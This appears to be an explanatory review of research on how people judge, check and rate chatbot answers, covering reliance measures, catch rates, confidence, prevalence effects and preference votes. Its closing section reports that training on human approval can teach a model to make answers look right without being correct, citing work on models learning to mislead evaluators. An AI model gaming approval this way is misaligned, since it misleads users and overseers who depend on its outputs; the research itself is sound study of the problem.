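# How Well Users Judge AI Outputs, and What Prompting and Revision Change

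## What it means to recognise a good AI answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, produce fluent answers to almost any request, and some of those answers are wrong. Users have to decide whether an answer is good enough to use. Researchers in psychology, medicine and human-computer interaction study how well people make that decision, and whether rewording a request or asking for changes leads to a better answer. Much of their vocabulary comes from older work on automated machinery and human advisers.

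For example, in *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* (2026), the British savings journalist Jenkin describes asking the free version of ChatGPT on 10 March 2026 about savings rates and then about where to put £25,000. Much of the advice was sensible, such as splitting the money between accounts and starting with a cash Isa, a British account that pays tax-free interest. But the reply also gave £85,000 as the most a national compensation scheme would cover if the bank failed, and that figure was out of date. The limit had been £85,000 since 2017 but rose to £120,000 on 1 December 2025, as the Bank of England had announced two weeks earlier in *PRA confirms FSCS deposit limit to be increased to £120,000* (2025).

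Jenkin noticed the mistake because he writes about savings for a living; nothing in the wording suggested it. He asked directly how much of his savings the scheme protected, and got £85,000 again. The chatbot gave the right figure only when he told it to reveal its source, and it then explained the change and linked to the scheme's website. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, responded that its models learn from data up to a certain date, and recommended the built-in web search. Search might well have corrected the figure, but a saver who had never heard of the change had little reason to switch it on.

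In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) classify how a user responds to an answer by what the user types next. Accepting means carrying on without visible doubt. Checking means asking for evidence or confirmation without offering a different answer, as Jenkin did when he demanded the source. Challenging means disputing the answer or giving a different one ("the limit is £120,000 now"). A user can also ask for a revised version, which the user then has to judge as well.

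### Trust and reliance

Asking people whether they trust a chatbot is a poor way to predict which of those moves they will make. Trust is an attitude, roughly the belief that someone or something will help when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the observable behaviour of acting on the advice or not. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but turn down a particular recommendation.

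What people say about AI can also differ from how they use it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained about its mathematics but used it anyway, in one case because nothing else was available at two in the morning. They thought more highly of human experts but consulted them less. Interviews like these show that the gap exists, but not how common it is. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations was 0.425, so their statements accounted for about 18% (0.425 squared) of the variation in what they did. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty change how much people rely on AI but not how much they trust it.

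Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right. A saver who planned around the chatbot's £85,000 limit would be over-relying on it. If the chatbot had given the correct figure of £120,000, a saver who remembered the old limit might have rejected it.

### Catch rates and false alarms

The usual way to score people who work with AI is to count how many of their final answers are correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers on the subject, 16 of which reported this kind of accuracy. This score can hide how well people judge the AI's answers. Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. User A accepts every answer. User B checks them, corrects 8 of the 20 wrong answers, and makes 8 of the 80 right ones wrong, so both users finish with 80 correct answers.

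| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final score | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80 | 0% | 0% |
| User B | 8 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 80 | 40% | 10% |

The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person notices and corrects. The false alarm rate is the share of its right answers that the person wrongly rejects. If the AI gets 80 of 100 answers right, User A, who accepts every answer without judging it, scores 80. User B corrects 8 of the 20 wrong answers but wrongly rejects 8 right ones, and so also scores 80. Whether User B's effort is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

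Neither rate takes account of what the person would have answered alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again, and they build two measures from the cases in which exactly one of the two, person or AI, started out right:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the correct advice.
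- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong. It is the share of them in which the person held on to the correct answer.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. They exclude cases where the AI merely confirmed the person's first answer, because it is impossible to tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. An older method, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, includes these cases, so someone who was wrong, got wrong advice and stayed wrong counts as having over-relied. Schemmer and colleagues object that this groups people who gave up a right answer because of the AI's advice with people who would have been wrong anyway.

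Real data show how far the measures can diverge. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer of CORA, an AI system that looks up medical texts and cites them, and could change their minds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts for the 736 decisions work out like this:

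| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |

RAIR is 110 out of 171, or 64.3%, and RSR is 31 out of 48, or 64.6%. The catch rate is much lower, at 34%, because physicians ended up right in only 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong. In 44 of those 92 cases, the physician was wrong too. RSR omits these cases because the physician had no correct answer to keep, but the catch rate counts them as missed errors. The false alarm rate is 67 out of 644, or about 10%.

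The rise in accuracy is a net figure. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. CORA scored 87.5% on these decisions, so the physicians would have done better by copying all its answers. Chanda and colleagues caution that some of the improvement may come simply from thinking again, since everyone got a second look at the question. The same caution applies to any study of this design.

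### Confidence: calibration and discrimination

Many studies ask people to rate how likely an answer is to be correct, rather than just accept or reject it. These ratings can be good in two separate ways.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a well-calibrated person is 70% confident in each of a batch of answers, about 70% of them turn out to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measures miscalibration by sorting confidence ratings into bands, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaging the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more ratings. Overconfidence and underconfidence both raise this average, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

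Discrimination is how well a person's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, regardless of how confident they are on average. The standard measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the person was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

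If an AI is right 80 times in 100, a user who rates every answer at 80% is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which 20 are wrong, so their AUC is 0.5. A second user who gives 60% to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one is very poorly calibrated but has an AUC of 1. The second user is much better able to catch mistakes, because rejecting every answer rated below 55% would catch all 20, while no rule based on the first user's ratings could separate right answers from wrong ones.

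In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people who mostly lacked specialist knowledge judged answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o by the accompanying explanations. Their AUCs were between 0.59 and 0.60, meaning they ranked the right answer above the wrong one in about six pairs out of ten, compared with five by chance. These models are now outdated, but the figures give a rough sense of how well such people can tell right answers from wrong ones.

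### Prompts, turns and three kinds of iteration

A prompt is the question or instruction a user gives the model, plus any text or files that go with it. An underspecified prompt omits information needed to produce the result the user wants. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, add that such a prompt allows several valid but inconsistent responses. In their example, the instructions for a travel-advice chatbot call for a friendly tone and rule out handling bookings but don't mention visas or the weather, so a reply that leaves out both still follows them.

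Users may not notice what they have left out of a prompt. When the consumer organisation Which? tested five free AI tools in 2026, its researchers asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning that they were in Britain. ChatGPT and Gemini answered that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, and ChatGPT cited American websites. British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. One could call this an error that the user needs to catch, or a fair answer about another country that the user might have avoided by adding two words to the prompt.

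A turn is one message from the user and the AI's reply. Iteration means changing an output over several turns, and the term covers three different activities.

*The user adds information.* Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete problems into pieces and revealed them one at a time. In one problem, a boy wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, which suggests he needs three hours. The last piece adds that two melt every 15 minutes, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. The three-hour answer fitted everything the user had disclosed by then but was wrong for the full task.

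*The user asks for a correction.* The user may supply the right fact, which the model then only has to adopt. If the user only expresses doubt, as in "are you sure?", the model has to find the mistake itself, if there is one. Jenkin's request for a source was closer to an expression of doubt, and it worked where repeating the question had not.

*The model revises its own work.* A user can ask for this ("reread your draft and improve it"), or the model can do it within a single turn without the user seeing. CORA searches its medical library and judges whether the passages it found are sufficient. If not, it rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds. It judged the passages sufficient for only 2,207 of 4,855 questions.

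An improvement may come from facts that the model never had, from the user's own knowledge, or from the model's work alone, and it means something different in each case. A study that reports only that "iteration helped" leaves out the source of the improvement, which users need to know.

### What studies can score

In a rating study, people score answers or state their confidence in them. These studies measure calibration, discrimination and preferences, but not what people would have done with the answers. In experiments with planted errors, researchers put mistakes in on purpose, so they know exactly which outputs are wrong and can measure catch rates and false alarm rates. However, the error rate is often unnatural. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, used an AI that could tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones 86% of the time, then picked the test cases so that it was right on only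 half. Trials with professionals test whether subject knowledge helps, but there are few of them. In 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices.

Model tests often involve no people. Laban and colleagues had a second language model play the user, and they present their results as evidence about models, not about users. Usage logs record real people pursuing their own purposes, but Biswas and Lin point out that a transcript omits private beliefs and checks made elsewhere, and doesn't show whether a check succeeded. Someone who looked up the savings limit on another site and then asked the next question would count as having accepted the answer. Surveys record attitudes and self-reports, which are only loosely related to what people do, as already described.

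Every one of these methods needs some standard for a good answer. For short factual questions that is easy. Steyvers and colleagues used trivia questions whose answers had a median length of two words, and human and automatic scoring agreed on 97% of them. Longer answers force the researcher to choose what counts. Which? marked its 15 personal-finance questions on accuracy, honesty, relevance, clarity and ethical responsibility, with equal weight for each. ChatGPT and Perplexity both finished on 60%, but Perplexity did better on honesty and ChatGPT on ethical responsibility, so different weights would have produced a winner. (Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, which is a fair point about any ranking of the tools.)

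Essays are hard to score because readers may not agree that a weak argument or a missing point is a fault. A false date is easier to test, since a researcher can plant one and count who finds it. Yang and colleagues observe that no task has a fixed set of requirements, because people have different priorities. For their own tests, they kept any requirement that at least one of three annotators thought important. Personal and moral advice is even harder to score because, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, there may be no single correct answer.

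## What theory predicts about checking AI work

User B's checking gained nothing overall, because B changed as many right answers to wrong ones as B corrected. Simple algebra shows when a reviewer's checking improves the overall result.

### When review raises accuracy

Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right, *q* the reviewer's catch rate, and *r* the false alarm rate, counting only false alarms that turn a right answer into a wrong one. Accuracy after review is *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*q*. Subtracting the AI's own accuracy, *a*, leaves the change due to review, which is (1 − *a*)*q* − *ar*. So review raises accuracy only if

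(1 − *a*)*q* > *ar*, or equivalently *r* < *q*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

When the AI is right 80% of the time, the reviewer can afford to spoil right answers at up to a quarter of the rate at which they correct wrong ones. At 95% the limit falls to a nineteenth. Take a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 5% of right answers:

| Per 100 answers | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
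|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 8 | 2 |
| Right answers spoiled | 4 | 4.75 |
| Right after review | 84 | 92.25 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but the better AI leaves fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) derives the same condition for AI models that revise answers, and notes that at 95% accuracy, a reviser who spoils more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if they correct every error. By the same formula, the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study would break even at a false alarm rate of just under 5%, about half their actual rate.

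Being good at a task doesn't guarantee being good at reviewing others' work on it. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) compared two AI reviewers that had each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly on their own. Both then reviewed another model's answers, 786 of which were right. One fixed 98 errors but changed 122 right answers to wrong ones, for a final score of 762. The other fixed 93 errors but changed only 66 right answers to wrong ones, for a final score of 813.

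*q* and *r* also tend to move together, since someone who overrides the AI more readily will both fix more errors and spoil more right answers. Improving accuracy depends on knowing when to override. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared a Claude Sonnet model with committees of three people on 3,957 questions. The committees were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Always using the committees' answers would have lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 62.5%, while always picking the right source would have raised it to 78.0%. None of the automatic rules tested for choosing between them came close to 78.0% on average.

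The inequality weights every mistake equally, which is often unrealistic. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled right answer, the reviewer of a 95%-accurate AI can tolerate ten times as many false alarms. Some false alarms also only waste time, as when someone rejects a correct figure, looks it up and finds the same figure.

### When a check is worth the effort

Time is the other half of the problem. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is often a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In its simplest form, a check pays if

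chance of an error × chance of finding it × loss avoided > cost of the check.

Suppose an AI draft has a 20% chance of containing a serious error, a six-minute check would catch it half the time, and an error that gets through takes 100 minutes to fix. The check saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 minutes on average, more than the six it takes. If the chance of an error drops to 5%, the check saves only 2.5 minutes, so skipping it is sensible. If the error would then take ten hours to fix, the check saves 15 minutes and is worthwhile again. Some over-reliance is therefore reasonable, and a volunteer in an online experiment, who loses little by being wrong, may check less than the same person would at work.

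Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. A simulated AI, right 80% of the time, suggested one of four exits, and some participants also saw its route highlighted as an explanation. The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. It reduced over-reliance in the largest ones, where following a line is much less work than searching for a way out. In another experiment, higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. The design favored the explanations because every wrong route visibly went through a wall. Mistakes in chatbot answers are seldom so easy to see. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of the answers containing a checkable claim appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a web address.

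*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) extends this reasoning to how long people should check. In its example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to deal with if missed. Checking is worthwhile when more than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. The best checking time is about 16 minutes when 20% of drafts are faulty and about 9 minutes when 5% are, but in both cases about 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. Until the AI is good enough that its drafts don't need checking, improvements save time but don't reduce the share of drafts sent out with errors. The exact result depends on the paper's assumptions about how searching works and on the user knowing the error rate.

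Few users know the AI's error rate. In the same example, a user would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that checking is unnecessary. A user who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does spends about 12 fewer minutes per task, but loses the equivalent of 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A user who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes.

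### Why people miss rare errors

Even people who intend to check carefully check less well when there is seldom anything to find. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that Wolfe and colleagues first showed it in visual search, where people missed 30% of targets when the target appeared in 1% of searches, compared with 7% when it appeared in 50%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

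Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may stop searching sooner, or they may need stronger evidence before they recognise something as a target. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* favours the second explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention.

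Fewer errors can get through in total even when the miss rate is higher. With Wolfe and colleagues' figures, people would miss 3.5 targets per 100 searches when half the searches contain one, and 0.3 per 100 when only 1% do. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling images missed more targets as these became rarer, but also raised fewer false alarms. That shift is partly useful for someone reviewing a very accurate AI, because the inequality allows so few false alarms, but the extra misses outweigh this benefit where one missed error can do serious harm.

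*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a related problem in factories and cockpits, where companies automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure the machine is doing it properly. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep paying effective attention to a display on which little happens, and operators stop monitoring a machine effectively once it has run without trouble for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The skills they need in an emergency also fade from lack of use. A chatbot user reads one answer at a time, so the half-hour limit may not apply, but the loss of skill could. For example, someone who no longer writes contracts may become worse at spotting a bad one.

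### What users infer from an AI's successes

To decide what to check, users have to guess where the AI is likely to be wrong. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the human generalisation function. It describes how people who have seen a model answer one question judge its chance of getting another right. They collected 18,972 of these judgments. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other.

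When people do generalise, a more capable model can mislead them more. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user may sensibly use the first model only for arithmetic but trust the second with all of mathematics, and so get more wrong answers from the more capable model. Of the eight models the researchers tested, GPT-4 matched human expectations best when users needed only 50% confidence to rely on an answer, and worst when they needed 99%. However, the gaps at 99% were small, the expectations came from a statistical model of the survey responses, and GPT-4 is long out of date.

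*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) finds that people expect AI to make more mistakes on problems that people find harder. On 414 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 was right 82% of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated to how difficult people found the problems. Participants still predicted that it would do worse on the harder ones, and they lost more faith in it after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. A user who thinks this way will check the difficult parts of an answer and skip the easy parts, where an AI may be just as likely to be wrong.

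The same habit can make people use AI for everything or for nothing. In another experiment, participants assigned each of 60 problems to either a person or the AI, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. People did better than the AI on easy problems (78% against 66%) and worse on hard ones (23% against 66%), so the best policy was to give the easy problems to a person and the hard ones to the AI. But when the AI had a name and a chatty manner, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as an impersonal black box.

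### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Experience corrects such beliefs only if its lessons are accurate. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting in which people learn with the one in which they apply what they learned. It calls the learning environment kind when the two match closely and wicked when they don't. In an example from Hogarth, quoted in Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game*, a weather forecaster soon finds out whether it rained. An emergency physician, though, may never hear what happened to a patient.

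Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Hogarth and colleagues retell the story of a New York physician in the early 20th century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions kept coming true because his hands were spreading the disease.

AI users work in both kinds of environment. A programmer who runs a script sees immediately if it crashes. A saver who believes a chatbot's outdated figure for deposit protection will probably never learn that it is wrong, because few banks fail, and each year without a failure will seem to confirm that the chatbot is reliable. Feedback can also be one-sided. Someone who rejects a correct answer and finds another way to do the job never learns that the answer was correct.

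### Is checking easier than producing?

People often defend using AI by arguing that checking an answer is easier than producing one. This claim has some support for professional work as a whole. Lijo reports that on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from real occupations, experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review an AI's attempt. But those figures don't measure how many errors the reviewers missed, and the time saved varies a great deal with the kind of work.

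Code with tests is close to the ideal case for checking. A computer can run the tests in seconds, as often as needed, and detect both errors and attempted corrections that break working code. But the tests cover only what somebody thought to test, so a program can pass them all and still do the wrong job. Software can also check each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, though people must still confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they meant. A proof in ordinary prose is usually easier to follow than to discover, but only for a reader who knows the field.

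A doctor checking an AI's medical answer can quickly look up a stated dose, but may have to think through the whole case again to notice a question the AI should have asked. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) similarly argues that, in legal drafting, a lawyer can check a citation against the record but can find a missing authority only by redoing the research. Tests of AI reviewers fit that view. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and all seven that no AI system caught were omissions. But in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though only a quarter to a third of either. Redoing the work therefore can't be the only way to find an omission, since an expert may already know what should be there.

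A strategy memo is the hardest case to check. Readers can verify its figures, but to judge whether a company should enter a new market, they would have to reassess its rivals and customers themselves. The result may take years to arrive, and even then nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. Readers can also easily believe they have checked the memo when they have only read it, because reading it is much faster than writing it.

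### Predictions that experiments can test

- If reviewers' catch and false alarm rates stay the same, the benefit of review shrinks as the AI improves, and becomes a loss once the false alarm rate exceeds *q*(1 − *a*)/*a*.
- People catch more errors when a check is cheap or the stakes are high. Explanations help only if they make checking easier than doing the task alone.
- People who overestimate the AI's accuracy finish sooner and let more errors through.
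- As errors become rarer, people miss a larger share of them and raise fewer false alarms.
- Errors in parts of a task that people find easy escape notice more often than equally visible errors in the hard parts.
- Practice improves judgment where people promptly learn whether the answer was right. Where they don't, it may raise their confidence without raising their catch rate.

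## Rating studies: what makes people believe or prefer an answer

Rating studies measure people's impression of how good an answer is before they decide whether to check it. The raters often know little about the subject and can judge only by the answer's wording, so the results mostly show which features of the wording make people believe or like an answer.

### What explanations leave out

Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that an AI's answers were correct. Each person saw 40 questions with the AI's answer and, in most cases, an explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions in ten subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' own confidence varied widely, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

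A model's "own confidence" is a probability that users don't normally see. As it writes, a language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to 1. If C came out at 0.46, the model's confidence in C was 46%. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and rescaled the probabilities of those two words in the same way.

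The models' hidden probabilities distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones much better than people's estimates did, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78, against about 0.6 for people who had read the explanations. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap: people's confidence was further from the true accuracy than the model's was. On the exam questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the AI was right. The explanations conveyed very little of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

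In a further experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long version typically had 115 words and the short one 34, while the third gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase, and a statistical test favoured there being no real difference.

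People responded sensibly to expressions of doubt, trusting "I am not sure" less than "I am somewhat sure". When the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed. They were re-analysing existing ratings, however, and did not test a chatbot that hedges when it should. Knowing that an answer was doubtful also didn't help people find a better one. Across all the exam-question experiments, participants went along with the AI 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI on the same questions.

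These figures are a baseline from older models. A user today can ask the model how sure it is. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. It graded these percentages with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The questions were deliberately awkward (one asks for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book), so the scores may be better on ordinary requests.

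The chat format itself seems to inflate a model's stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six openly available models the same answers twice, once as the model's own reply and once as something the user had written. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. A user might therefore get a less inflated estimate by pasting the answer into the prompt as their own suggestion. The study tested models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

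### Who is supposed to have written it

Beliefs about the author affect ratings even when the text is identical. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave 505 people 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as arguing that people should stay afraid of snakes because that fear had long saved lives. Participants rated how logical each comment was on a five-point scale. Each participant saw either the same authorship label on every comment or no labels. In reality, people had written all the comments with AI assistance.

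| Label | Logic rating of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

Ratings of the sound comments barely changed with the label, so the two labels that put a human first raised ratings only for the bad arguments. Participants who saw those labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less critically, but they were just as confident in their ratings as people who saw the AI labels. Compared with no label, the human labels made people more lenient, while the AI label did not make them harsher.

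This bias probably matters more when AI text arrives through a colleague, because someone reading a chatbot's reply knows where it came from. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean that AI had polished a person's ideas, but a colleague could easily use the same description for a report that AI mostly generated. The experiment may understate how many fallacies people miss in ordinary reading, because participants had just read an introduction to fallacies and half the comments contained a fallacy.

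### Votes between two answers

There is far more data on which of two answers people prefer than on how likely they think an answer is to be right. The best-known source is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A user types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both bad". The site then reveals the models' names. By June 2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

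To turn votes into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired contests. It gives each AI model a strength, *β*, chosen to fit the votes as well as possible, where

chance that A beats B = *σ*(*β*<sub>A</sub> − *β*<sub>B</sub>), with *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

Two models with equal strength *β* each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a model that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. But anything voters like raises *β*, so a model that writes long, neatly formatted replies may rank above one that is right more often.

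LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the site, tried to separate the two with a method called style control. It adds the differences in style between the two replies to the same equation:

chance that A beats B = *σ*(*β*<sub>A</sub> − *β*<sub>B</sub> + *γ*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + …)

Each *z* is the difference between the replies on one feature, such as length or the number of headings, and each *γ* is the estimated effect of that feature on voters. Differences in length are relative, so 40 tokens against 20 is a large difference and 520 against 500 is a tiny one. Fitting the strengths and the *γ* values together gives strengths that apply, in effect, to replies of matching style.

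Length had by far the largest effect, with a *γ* of 0.249, while lists, headings and bold text each had 0.031 or less. By the formula, a reply one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival would win about 56% of the time. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The effects of these features are hard to separate. When LMSYS left length out of the equation, the *γ* for lists more than tripled, because long replies tend to have more lists.

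*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) gives a somewhat different picture, based on 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site that the French government runs. With all the features in one equation, varied vocabulary raised the odds of winning by 16.8% per standard deviation, bold text by 11.0% and length by 8.3%. If two replies were otherwise equal, the one with the advantage would win roughly 54%, 53% and 52% of the time, respectively. Small advantages still add up over thousands of votes, and the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Bold text mattered less in conversations with several turns, perhaps because people who stay longer read more closely. The data can't establish the reason, because users choose whether to continue.

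Tone affects votes too. Arena had an AI model sort replies by tone and found that very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative replies beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

### Is a preference for style a mistake?

These vote analyses don't show that voters are being fooled, since a longer reply may be more complete and headings can make a complicated answer easier to use. If style were only a distraction, adjusting for it should bring the rankings closer to independent tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this and found no sign that the adjusted rankings measured ability better, so they recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

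Experiments that vary the style or add errors are more informative here. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, longer explanations made people more confident without helping them spot errors, so at least some of the appeal of length is a mistake. *Style Over Substance*, by Wu and Aji, had crowd workers and experts compare answers with deliberate flaws. The raters judged answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A false date is harder to notice than bad grammar because the reader has to know or look up the right date.

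But voters do seem to reward accuracy. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, added an accuracy score to an analysis of about 128,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, and found that voters valued accuracy more than any other attribute. This doesn't necessarily contradict Steyvers and colleagues, because people on Arena write their own prompts and may often know something about the subject. However, the accuracy scores came from another AI model, which might favor a confident style, as voters do. When Fradkin and colleagues sorted the scores into low, middle and high, a second AI judge agreed with the first on an estimated 81% of replies.

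The same analysis shows how much tastes differ. Fradkin and colleagues used their statistical model to simulate a service that collects replies from ten AI models and shows the user one. When the service chose by the prompt alone, its choice beat the single best model 54% of the time. When it also considered the user's tastes, that rose to 65%, even though the chosen models had lower benchmark scores on average. Some users want tables and detail and others want a short paragraph, so part of the disagreement between voters comes from taste rather than error.

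### How often expert graders agree

Experts also disagree about which of two pieces of work is better. For its GDPval benchmark, OpenAI had experienced professionals compare work from AI models with work from people in their own field, without knowing which was which. Pairs of graders agreed about 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with the professionals about 66% of the time. A single expert's verdict is therefore weak evidence of what another expert would choose, though averages over many comparisons can still be reliable. A user who rejects work that one expert approved hasn't necessarily misjudged it.

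Agreement between evaluators is far from perfect even when there is a correct answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts on whether programs worked. The correlation between their verdicts and whether the programs actually worked was only 0.49, so the evaluators were probably making some of the same mistakes.

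### When approval becomes the training signal

Shared mistakes matter because AI companies train models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters reward answers that merely look right, training can make answers look right without making them more correct.

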